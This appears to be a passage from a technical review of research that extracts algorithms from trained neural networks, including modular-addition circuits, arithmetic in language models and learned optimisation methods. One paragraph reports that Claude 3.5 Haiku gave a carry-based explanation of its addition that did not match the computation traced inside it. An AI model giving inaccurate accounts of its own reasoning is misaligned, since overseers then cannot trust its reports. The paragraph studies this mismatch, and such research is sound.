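| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formulas on bits | 15 | 10 |
| General search over formulas | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

MIPS recovered a program for binary addition but failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fits it exactly. Others, such as those that report the most frequent number so far, compute with continuous quantities that don't divide naturally into discrete states. Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, which wrote correct programs for 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison shows that MIPS can find programs without learning from human-written code,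 though today's language models are far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains a network, the Discrete Transformer, during training so that its parts are easy to read afterwards. Each number in the network's internal list is a separate variable, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes many quantities in one list. Each component appends a new variable without altering the old ones. An attention head can only copy one earlier value, and all arithmetic takes place in tiny networks that usually take two variables each. Early in training, each component uses a mixture of the options available to it, and training gradually sharpens the mixture until only one option remains.

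To extract the code, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value within a window. A search program finds a formula for each tiny network. They then trace the variables backwards from the output. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplified to

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2 x₁ x₂

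which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. A programmer would normally use a logical operation here, so the formula looks unusual, but the two are equivalent.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, most of them from the MIPS collection. MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can also handle continuous quantities, and its programs had small errors on five such tasks, including a damped spring. Where the programs failed, their accuracy ranged from 99 per cent on binary addition and 98 per cent on matching brackets to 67 per cent on a division task and 2 per cent on motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues had also excluded tasks whose rules their search program could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

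The Discrete Transformer's constraints can cause failures. Deciding whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s failed when each tiny network could take only two variables, but worked when it could take three. The constraints can also determine which algorithm the network learns. The network normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic components, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. Code extracted from a Discrete Transformer is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer does on the same task.

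### Why extrapolation is evidence of an algorithm

Extracting an algorithm during training can also show how it forms. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network of 100 neurons to report whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A two-state machine can do this by switching state at every 1 and keeping the same state at every 0. The training set contained all 2,046 sequences of up to ten digits. The trained network was also correct on sequences of up to 10,000 digits, although the loss did not reward this.

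To see why, van Rossem and Saxe extracted a machine from the network after each pass through the training data. They treated the hidden state reached after each sequence as a state of the machine, so sequences that led to the same activations shared a state. At first the machine had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training sequence, which is a way of memorising the answers. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge. When every transition eventually led back to an existing state, the error fell suddenly for sequences of all lengths.

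The proposed explanation for why hidden states merge relies on continuity, meaning that the network produces similar outputs from states that lie close together. When one state already gives the right answer and another does not, moving the second towards the first quickly reduces the loss. The two states stay together only if they should give the same answers for every possible continuation of the input. The sequences 1 and 100 meet this condition because both contain an odd number of 1s, but 1 and 11 fail it because 11 contains an even number. All 103,460 pairs that merged met the condition.

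According to the theory, merging also requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. The experiments showed a sharp boundary, with networks on one side fitting the training data but scoring no better than chance on sequences of 100 digits, and networks on the other side scoring perfectly. The theory covers only what happens to pairs of nearby states during training, so it may be incomplete.

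Extrapolation is evidence of an algorithm because memorised answers cover only sequences the network has seen. It had seen none of the 2,048 sequences of eleven binary digits, and the number of sequences doubles with each further digit. A machine with finitely many states can process sequences of any length. If all its transitions lead back to states it already has, and it is equivalent to the correct two-state machine, it is right at every length, including those nobody has tested.

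However, extrapolation does not reveal which algorithm a network uses. The final machine had many more than two states because some pairs that could have merged never did. A standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state version. That version describes what the network computes, but the network distinguishes between cases that the two-state version treats as the same. Two networks could extrapolate equally well and have different redundant states.

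The evidence is less clear for transformers. When van Rossem and Saxe trained one on subtraction with remainders, its attention patterns merged, but they saw no clear merging in its hidden states. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrite a small, ordinary transformer as a program in a language whose operations mirror the transformer's own. The full program would be enormous, with a variable for every path through the layers, so they prune it in stages, removing whatever has little effect on the output. They accept the pruned program if it matches the transformer's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

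Transformers that worked on inputs longer than those in training often yielded short programs, such as one that checks brackets by counting them, while those that failed on longer inputs did not. This supports the link between extrapolation and a compact algorithm. However, the rewriting requires that a linear step can replace the rescaling step in each layer, which tends to be true for the transformers that extrapolate. Where it is not true, the method could fail even if the transformer contains a compact algorithm.

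## Do networks trained on arithmetic rediscover the textbook method?

Networks trained on arithmetic occasionally rediscover the textbook method. Michaud and colleagues extracted a program for binary addition from a recurrent network and found that it used the schoolbook method, with a carry. But the network received the numbers one digit at a time, which suits that method. The transformers that researchers have examined most closely receive both numbers whole and add them in other ways. Their computations do not loop, because the input passes through the layers only once per answer, or once per digit when a language model writes out a long number. This report includes them because they are the best-documented cases of networks that use unfamiliar algorithms.

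Most of this work concerns modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 on reaching a fixed size, the modulus. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The textbook method is to add the two numbers and subtract the modulus if the sum equals or exceeds it. A network can't start this way because it receives each number as an arbitrary token, like a word, rather than as a quantity. Training has to find a list of numbers, called an embedding, to represent each token. The network then scores every possible answer and outputs the highest-scoring one.

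### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition. They found that the networks arrange the numbers around a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this the Clock algorithm and described an alternative to it.

In the Clock algorithm, the embedding of a number a is the point (cos wa, sin wa). The constant w is the angle between consecutive numbers, which on an ordinary clock face is 30 degrees. Multiplying the coordinates of two such points in the right combination adds their angles:

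cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 3 + 5 modulo 12, the angles are 90 and 150 degrees. The products give the point at 240 degrees, which represents 8. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for its neighbours on the circle.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies inside the circle in the direction of 120 degrees, half of 240. The midpoints for 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 lie in the same direction, while those for 0 + 8 and 10 + 10 lie in the opposite direction, at 300 degrees. All pairs that add up to 8 therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre, some at the centre itself, and each other answer has its own line. The network has to compute which slice of the disc contains the midpoint.

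Doubling the midpoint's angle resolves this, since 120 and 300 degrees both double to 240 (600 degrees is 240 plus a full turn). A network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. It can compute the absolute value of x by applying the usual nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both x and −x and adding the results. The table shows how both algorithms compute 3 + 5, using a simple version of Pizza that Zhong and colleagues give as an example. The trained networks use a more complicated approximation.

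| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Embed 3 and 5 | (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5) | (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5) |
| Combine the points | multiply: (−0.5, −0.87), at 240° | average: (−0.43, 0.75), at 120° |
| Double the angle | not needed | (−0.32, −0.61), at about 243° |
| Scores of 7, 8 and 9 | 0.87, 1, 0.87 | 0.58, 0.69, 0.61 |

Pizza's accuracy depends on the difference a − b. As two numbers move apart on the circle, their midpoint moves towards the centre, and the score of the right answer shrinks in proportion to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor is 0.87 for 3 + 5, 0.5 for 2 + 6, and zero for 1 + 7, whose points lie directly opposite each other. The midpoint for 2 + 8 is also the centre, although the answer is 10, so later steps cannot distinguish 2 + 8 from 1 + 7.

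Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle usually don't on another. Zhong and colleagues tested a Pizza network on addition modulo 59. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The embedding also contained three companion circles, on which pairs that were nearly opposite on the original circles lay close together. With all six circles, accuracy was 100 per cent.

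### Which networks learn which

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares the effect on each score of a small change to the first number's embedding with the effect of the same change to the second number's. The effects are equal in Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings, but differ in Clock, which multiplies them, so that the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity of the two effects was 99 per cent in one trained network and 33 per cent in another.

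The second measurement is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. A value near zero means the difference largely determines the score, as in Pizza. The ratio was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. Zhong and colleagues also tried to predict the first network's scores from each algorithm's formula, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

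Zhong and colleagues fixed the Pizza network's attention so that every token always received the same weight, which allows the layer only to add embeddings. The Clock network had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input, so it can multiply one quantity by another. They then trained many networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. The networks learned Pizza when the share of ordinary attention was below a certain threshold and Clock when it was above. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers. All the networks in this comparison were perfectly accurate on sums held back from training, so nobody could have told from their answers which method they had learned.

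Clock looks like a known method in unfamiliar form, since it relies on ordinary trigonometry and resembles reading a clock. Pizza is more plausibly a method nobody had recorded. It can be written in a few lines, and it predicts the network's scores better than the obvious known alternative does. However, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the study had circular embeddings, and the share was below 12 per cent among those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

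### One procedure or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one abstract procedure. They liken it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one split a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. To find 3 + 5 modulo 12, for example, one can work modulo 3, which gives 2, and modulo 4, which gives 0. The numbers below 12 that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those divisible by 4 are 0, 4 and 8. Only 8 is in both of these sets, which mathematicians call cosets, so the answer is 8.

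The number 59 is prime, so the theorem cannot be used to split it, but a network can still do something similar. On one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues found, consecutive numbers sit 17 places apart, so the nearest neighbours of 8 are 1 and 15, followed by 53 and 22. On another, consecutive numbers sit 3 places apart, so the nearest neighbours are 28 and 47, followed by 48 and 27. Each circle gives a run of numbers centred on 8, and again only 8 is in both. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset, and they show that idealised neurons respond to these runs. Instead of crossing out candidates, the network adds up each one's scores across the circles, and the right answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores well on every circle.

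A few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that with m circles of random spacing and modulus n, the right answer's total score exceeds every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this requires 4 circles for modulus 59 and 6 for modulus 590. The number of circles in McCracken and colleagues' trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with an idealised wave and keep perfect accuracy, but transformers needed extra terms after the first layer. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks learned circles that produce exact cosets more often than other circles. But they often learned only one such circle alongside others that were not exact, so McCracken and colleagues gave up their original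 idea that networks use the theorem itself.

This unification works partly because the shared description leaves out how the network combines the two embeddings, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare them to implementations of breadth-first search that store their data differently. So Clock and Pizza could be the same algorithm at one level of detail and different ones at a finer level.

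A later study, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), found little difference even at the finer level. The researchers examined the inputs to the neurons in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these inputs would form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as averaging predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

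This evidence comes from the middle of the computation, closer to the disputed step than the final scores that Zhong and colleagues mainly relied on. However, it comes from observing geometry rather than from intervening on the networks. If it holds up, transformers of this kind normally learn the unfamiliar algorithm, and people misread them as using the one that was easier to recognise.

Recent work examines how these procedures arise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes trained two-layer networks as taking a vote among circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent circles does not explain why training finds them, and looks for the cause in statistics of the training data. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a single neuron on this task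 need not tie it to a single circle. The theorems of McCracken and Moisescu-Pareja assume that each neuron is tied to one circle. That assumption therefore rests on observations of trained networks, and it might not hold under other training conditions.

A parallel dispute concerns group multiplication, of which modular addition is one example. Another is combining two reorderings of five objects by doing one after the other. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks generalise the Clock by representing each reordering as a table of numbers, known as a representation, and multiplying the tables. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks use cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the first object to third place. *Towards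 a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then sought a single account. McCracken and colleagues favour the coset account and conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they tested only the groups of modular addition.

### Addition inside a language model

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes 36 + 59. They approximated its feed-forward layers with 30 million easier-to-interpret units, called features, and traced which ones influenced the answer.

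"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths in a model adding 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can therefore be off by several units without changing the result.

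Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the computation for this longer prompt, they found the same features as before. The model had memorised the table of one-digit sums, as people do, but it got the tens from an estimate of the whole sum and not from a carry. They attribute the mismatch between explanation and computation to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a separate process. The model's explanation describes how people add, so it is poor evidence of which algorithm the network runs.

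The feature for adding 6 and 9 also responds outside explicit sums. In one text, it helps predict the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36, and the journal's founding date. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This supports the view that the model combines familiar parts, a memorised table and an estimate, in an unfamiliar way. However, the swap tested only the path for the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

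### Trigonometry or a bag of rules?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models use a form of the Clock. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the hidden state for a number encodes its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and its size along a straight line. They call this shape a helix.

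For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 places 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is 180 after removing a full turn, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this larger circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so slight noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle of period 10 separates them by 36 degrees, so it can fix the last digit while the larger circle gives the approximate sum, much as separate pathways do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

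Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea in GPT-J by patching in a reconstruction of a number's hidden state that kept only the helix. On average this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original state and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. They also found that attention carries both numbers' helices to the final token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the sum's helix. Clock and Pizza differ in that step, so the evidence that the model uses circles is stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock method.

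Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a very different conclusion about largely the same models. They describe a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Together these rules favour 158, though no single rule is enough to find it. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer were enough for accurate arithmetic, and 91 per cent of these fitted a rule type the researchers had defined.

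Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues also found that more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but that together these rules gave the right answer less support. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation, which would mean the networks have no compact method to recover.

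The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that reads the circle of period 10 and responds around one position would look like a rule for answers with a certain last digit. Finding that removing neurons harms only some answers does not show which account is right either. In the modular networks of McCracken and colleagues, each neuron also covers only some answers, yet the whole network has a short description. The key question is whether later neurons depend on one shared representation of the sum. Patching gives some evidence that they do in GPT-J, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found the sum's helix less influential in Llama 3.1 8B and suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods the model uses. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

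Both studies used numbers that fit into a single token, which hides the individual digits. Models that handle digits separately come closer to the school method. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez found that transformers trained on multi-digit addition process the digit positions in parallel and use different algorithms for different positions.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how the language model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum from left to right, so each digit can depend on a carry from columns it has not yet written. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. They contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1 and the first digit is 1 +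 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the true quantity is 1.98, a little noise can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit too large by one. Off-by-one errors did cluster where the quantity was close to a whole number.

Probes could often recover the correct digit from the model's hidden states even when the model output a wrong one, and Wen and colleagues used inconsistencies between probed quantities to correct some of the model's errors. The pattern of errors is better evidence than the probes that the model estimates carries, because it comes from the model's own output. If this explanation is right, Qwen3-4B uses the columns and carries of the textbook method but estimates the carries instead of computing them exactly.

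## What happens to an optimisation method when its steps are learned?

Gradient descent is an optimisation method designed entirely by people. Researchers have tried leaving some of the design to training. One approach keeps the form of a known method and trains the numbers inside it, so researchers already know which algorithm to compare the result with. The other replaces the whole method with a recurrent network, which must also learn the form of the step.

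### Training the weights of a known method

The best-studied example comes from signal processing. The task is to recover a long list of numbers x from a shorter list of measurements b = Ax, where A is a known matrix. Many lists fit the same measurements, but we can often find x if it is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. A small patch of an image, for example, may combine only a few patterns out of hundreds.

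A standard method for this is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Each of its steps is

new x = S_θ( x + (1/L) · Aᵀ(b − Ax) )

The expression inside the brackets is a gradient descent step that improves the fit to the measurements. L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which makes 1/L a conservative step size. The function S_θ then moves each entry towards zero by the threshold θ, or sets it to zero if it is within θ of zero. With θ = 0.05, 0.30 becomes 0.25 and −0.03 becomes 0. When θ = λ/L, these operations together minimise the Lasso cost, which is half the squared misfit plus a penalty λ times the sum of the entries' absolute values.

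ISTA can be slow even on a tiny problem. Suppose A has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the true signal is (0, 0, 1). The measurements are (0.6, 0.8), which the less sparse list (0.6, 0.8, 0) would fit equally well. Here L is 2, and a penalty of 0.1 gives θ = 0.05. The first step from zero gives (0.25, 0.35, 0.45). After that, no entry changes by more than about 0.01 per step, and the first two entries, which should be zero, only reach it at steps 42 and 46. The third entry settles at 0.9 instead of 1 because the threshold shrinks it at every step.

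Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, turned ISTA into a network by rewriting its step as

new x = S_θ( W₁b + W₂x )

This is ISTA if W₁ = Aᵀ/L and W₂ = I − AᵀA/L, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Gregor and LeCun instead trained both matrices and the thresholds so that a fixed number of steps would come as close as possible to the correct answer. They called the result LISTA, for "learned ISTA". On image patches described by 100 patterns, one LISTA step was as accurate as 18 steps of FISTA, a faster variant of ISTA. With 400 patterns, one LISTA step was as accurate as 35 FISTA steps. Each LISTA step can require more arithmetic, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps.

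LISTA can improve on ISTA because it only has to work on inputs like those in its training set, whereas ISTA has to work on all inputs. However, LISTA is not guaranteed to converge if it runs for more steps than it did in training. For years, researchers also knew little about what it had learned. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a review of such networks, reports that LISTA's convergence rate was unknown and that it was hard to tell what the best weights should look like.

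### What the trained weights turned out to be

Requiring the true signal x* to be a fixed point constrains the weights. If the network has reached x*, the measurements are b = Ax*, so the next step computes S_θ((W₁A + W₂)x*). For this to leave every sparse signal unchanged, W₁A + W₂ must equal I and θ must be zero. In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this for networks whose weights differ between layers. If such a network converges to every sufficiently sparse signal without noise, then in later layers W₂ must approach I − W₁A and the thresholds must approach zero.

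They then measured both quantities in a 16-layer network whose training had imposed no such condition. The difference between W₂ and I − W₁A shrank towards zero in the later layers, and so did the thresholds. Imposing the relation from the start, which removes one of the two matrices, gave the same final accuracy. The step then becomes

new x = S_θ( x + W₁(b − Ax) )

which is ISTA with a different matrix and a threshold that changes from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues also proved that suitable weights make the error shrink by at least a constant factor per layer when there is no noise. ISTA generally can't do this until it has settled on which entries are zero. Its fixed penalty forces a compromise, since a large penalty speeds up convergence but makes the answer less accurate. A network can start with high thresholds, which remove false entries, and finish with low ones, which distort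 the true entries less.

The remaining matrix does not need training either. *ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute it from A alone. Each row should give 1 when multiplied by the matching column of A and as close to 0 as possible with the others, so that each entry of the signal interferes little with the rest. In the small example, multiplying the third column of A by the second gives 0.8. The row (5/7, 5/7) gives 1 with the third column but only 0.71 with each of the others. Suitable rows for the first two entries are (1, −1/3) and (−1/2, 1).

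With these rows, a threshold of 5/7 of the largest possible remaining error is always enough to remove the false entries if the signal has only one non-zero entry. If that entry is no larger than 1, the thresholds are 5/7, then (5/7)², and so on.

| Step | ISTA | Computed matrix, falling thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.23, 0.34, 0.47 | 0, 0, 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.19, 0.28, 0.54 | 0, 0, 0.97 |
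| 46 | 0, 0, 0.89 | 0, 0, 1.00 |

Most of the gain here comes from the thresholds. Using Aᵀ as the matrix would also work, but the error would be multiplied by 0.8 at each step instead of 0.71. Setting the thresholds requires knowing how many non-zero entries the signal has and how large they can be. In a trained network, this information comes from the training examples.

In the ALISTA network, training sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer. For 16 layers, 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, this reduces the number of trained values from about two million to 32. Training took 6 minutes instead of about 1.5 hours, with comparable accuracy. The learned thresholds stayed roughly proportional to the largest remaining error, in line with the theory. Nearly everything that had looked learned therefore followed from A, and the 32 trained numbers adapt the method to typical signals.

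This conclusion holds only for networks trained to recover the true signal. Hauptmann and Öktem separate the choice of architecture, which defines how a network computes, from the learning problem, which defines what it computes. In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) changed the learning problem by training LISTA to minimise the Lasso cost. In the example, this would make 0.9 the right answer for the third entry instead of 1. They proved that if the weights settle with depth and the network converges to the Lasso solution for all inputs, its later layers must become ordinary ISTA steps with learned step sizes. A trained 40-layer network behaved as predicted, while ALISTA, whose matrix is wrong for this goal, failed to converge. The same architecture can therefore learn different procedures depending on the loss.

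Ablin and colleagues also explain why steps larger than ISTA's can be safe. The step size 1/L is chosen to be safe when all the columns of A are in use, but once most entries are zero, only a few columns are. In the example, when only the third column remains in use, the relevant eigenvalue falls from 2 to 1, so the step size can double. At step 46 of the table, a doubled step would take ISTA's third entry from 0.89 to exactly 0.9.

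A later paper, *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021), adds momentum, described below, and leaves even fewer numbers to set. In *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020) instead use a recurrent network to choose the step sizes and thresholds for each input, because values that suit the average input may suit a particular one badly. This improves accuracy most on the harder recovery problems, but it also makes part of the method a learned procedure without a description again.

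### Why trained step sizes zigzag

Gradient descent can be hard to interpret even when only its step sizes are learned. In *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, Takabe and Wadayama (2020) trained a separate step size for each of 25 steps on a least-squares problem with 300 unknowns. Gradient descent converged much faster with the learned step sizes than with the best constant one, but the learned values zigzagged between small and large, which conventional theory did not explain.

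On a bowl-shaped function, a step of size γ multiplies the error in a direction of curvature c by 1 − γc. In the first worked example of gradient descent, the curvature was 2 and the step size 0.25, so each step halved the error. Most functions curve more steeply in some directions than in others. If the curvatures range from 1 to 10, a constant step size must stay below 0.2, or the error in the steepest direction will never shrink. The best constant step size is 2/11, or about 0.182.

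Two different step sizes do better, even though one is far above that limit. The table shows the factor by which each step, and each pair of steps, multiplies the error.

| Curvature | Step of 0.115 | Step of 0.431 | Both steps | Two steps of 0.182 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5.5 | 0.37 | −1.37 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.15 | −3.31 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The larger step alone more than triples the error in the steepest direction, and using it twice would multiply that error by 11. But the smaller step cuts the error in that direction to 15 per cent, so the two steps together halve it. Together they leave at most 50 per cent of the error in any direction, compared with 67 per cent for two constant steps.

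These two sizes are the Chebyshev steps for this range. For T steps and curvatures from c₁ to c₂, the general formula is

γ_t = 1 / [ (c₂ + c₁)/2 + (c₂ − c₁)/2 · cos((2t + 1)π / 2T) ],  t = 0, …, T − 1

The name comes from the Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as close to zero as possible over a given interval. T steps multiply the error by a polynomial in the curvature, and the step sizes with the best worst-case result make it a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial. As T grows, the average rate of convergence per step approaches the best possible for methods that use only gradients.

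Takabe and Wadayama sorted the trained step sizes by value and found them close to the Chebyshev steps, especially among the smaller ones. The order of the steps does not affect the final error, so the Chebyshev formula cannot explain the zigzag. The zigzag came from the training, which optimised one step first and then added the others one at a time. By simulating these stages, Takabe and Wadayama also predicted the order, including how it changed with the initial step sizes. These predictions are stronger evidence than the similar values alone.

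The trained steps do not match the Chebyshev steps exactly. With six steps and curvatures from 1 to 9, the worst-case factor was 0.262 for the best constant step size, 0.074 for the trained steps and 0.029 for the Chebyshev steps. Training reduces the average error, so it favours the most common curvatures over the extremes. In a 15-step comparison, the trained sequence was slightly more accurate at the end, but the Chebyshev sequence was better when both were repeated.

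The zigzag was therefore close to a known method in an unfamiliar form. Takabe and Wadayama mention that the same sequence had appeared in work on random sampling, and they adapted it from a method for averaging values across a network. They then applied it without training to other iterative methods, including ISTA. *Accelerating Convergence of Stein Variational Gradient Descent via Deep Unfolding* (2024) uses Chebyshev steps in the same way to speed up a method for approximating probability distributions.

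### The algorithmic alignment gap

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that building a network from a known algorithm doesn't guarantee that the trained network will be easy to interpret. One can describe every LISTA network as a form of sparse recovery, whatever its weights are, but this doesn't explain what the weights of a particular network do. Ordinary training may move them to values with no clear relation to the original algorithm. Zhang and colleagues call this discrepancy the algorithmic alignment gap.

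Their remedy is to set the initial weights so that the network carries out the algorithm exactly, then limit how far training can move the weights. They apply it to recognising textures in images, starting from a fixed procedure that measures statistics of the image's details at different scales. They also prove that, under a stability condition, restricting this movement limits how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data.

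However, two sets of weights can be close together and still carry out different procedures. In a direction of curvature 10, gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.19 and diverges with 0.21. Weights can also change a lot during training and still have a clear meaning. LISTA's trained matrices no longer matched ISTA's, but they had a definite relation to A, which researchers took eight years to prove. A trained network that seems to have lost its interpretation may therefore just need more analysis.

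### Optimisers learned from scratch

A learned optimiser does the work of gradient descent, but with no known method built into its steps. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, used a recurrent network for this and asked whether it had rediscovered known techniques. Its steps are

new h = F(h, g)

new x = x + w · (new h)

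where x is one of the numbers under adjustment, g is the slope of the loss with respect to x, and w is a fixed list of weights that turns the hidden state into a change in x. Every x has its own hidden state, but all of them share the same F and w. The network receives only g, so it has no direct information about x, the loss or the number of steps so far.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks: fitting random linear regressions; finding the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², which lies in a curved valley with steep sides; training a small network to separate two crescents of points; and training a larger network, with 82,250 weights, to recognise handwritten digits. They compared these with three standard optimisers, trying 2,500 settings of each. On all four tasks, the learned optimisers had the lowest loss averaged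 over a run, the quantity they were trained to minimise. On linear regression, the learned optimiser had lost its early lead by late in the run, when momentum was still reducing the loss.

To see what an optimiser does in a given state, they held the hidden state h fixed and plotted the change in x against the gradient g. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line through the origin whose steepness is the step size (or learning rate). Known techniques change this line in recognisable ways, so the plot gives a common way to compare optimisers whose hidden states look nothing alike.

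**Momentum** is the technique of carrying part of each change over into the next. It keeps a velocity v and updates it by

new v = βv + αg

where α is negative, so that x moves downhill. If β is 0.9, about 35 per cent of a gradient's effect on the velocity remains after ten further steps, and if β is 0.5, only 0.1 per cent remains. On the plot, a stored velocity shifts the whole line up or down.

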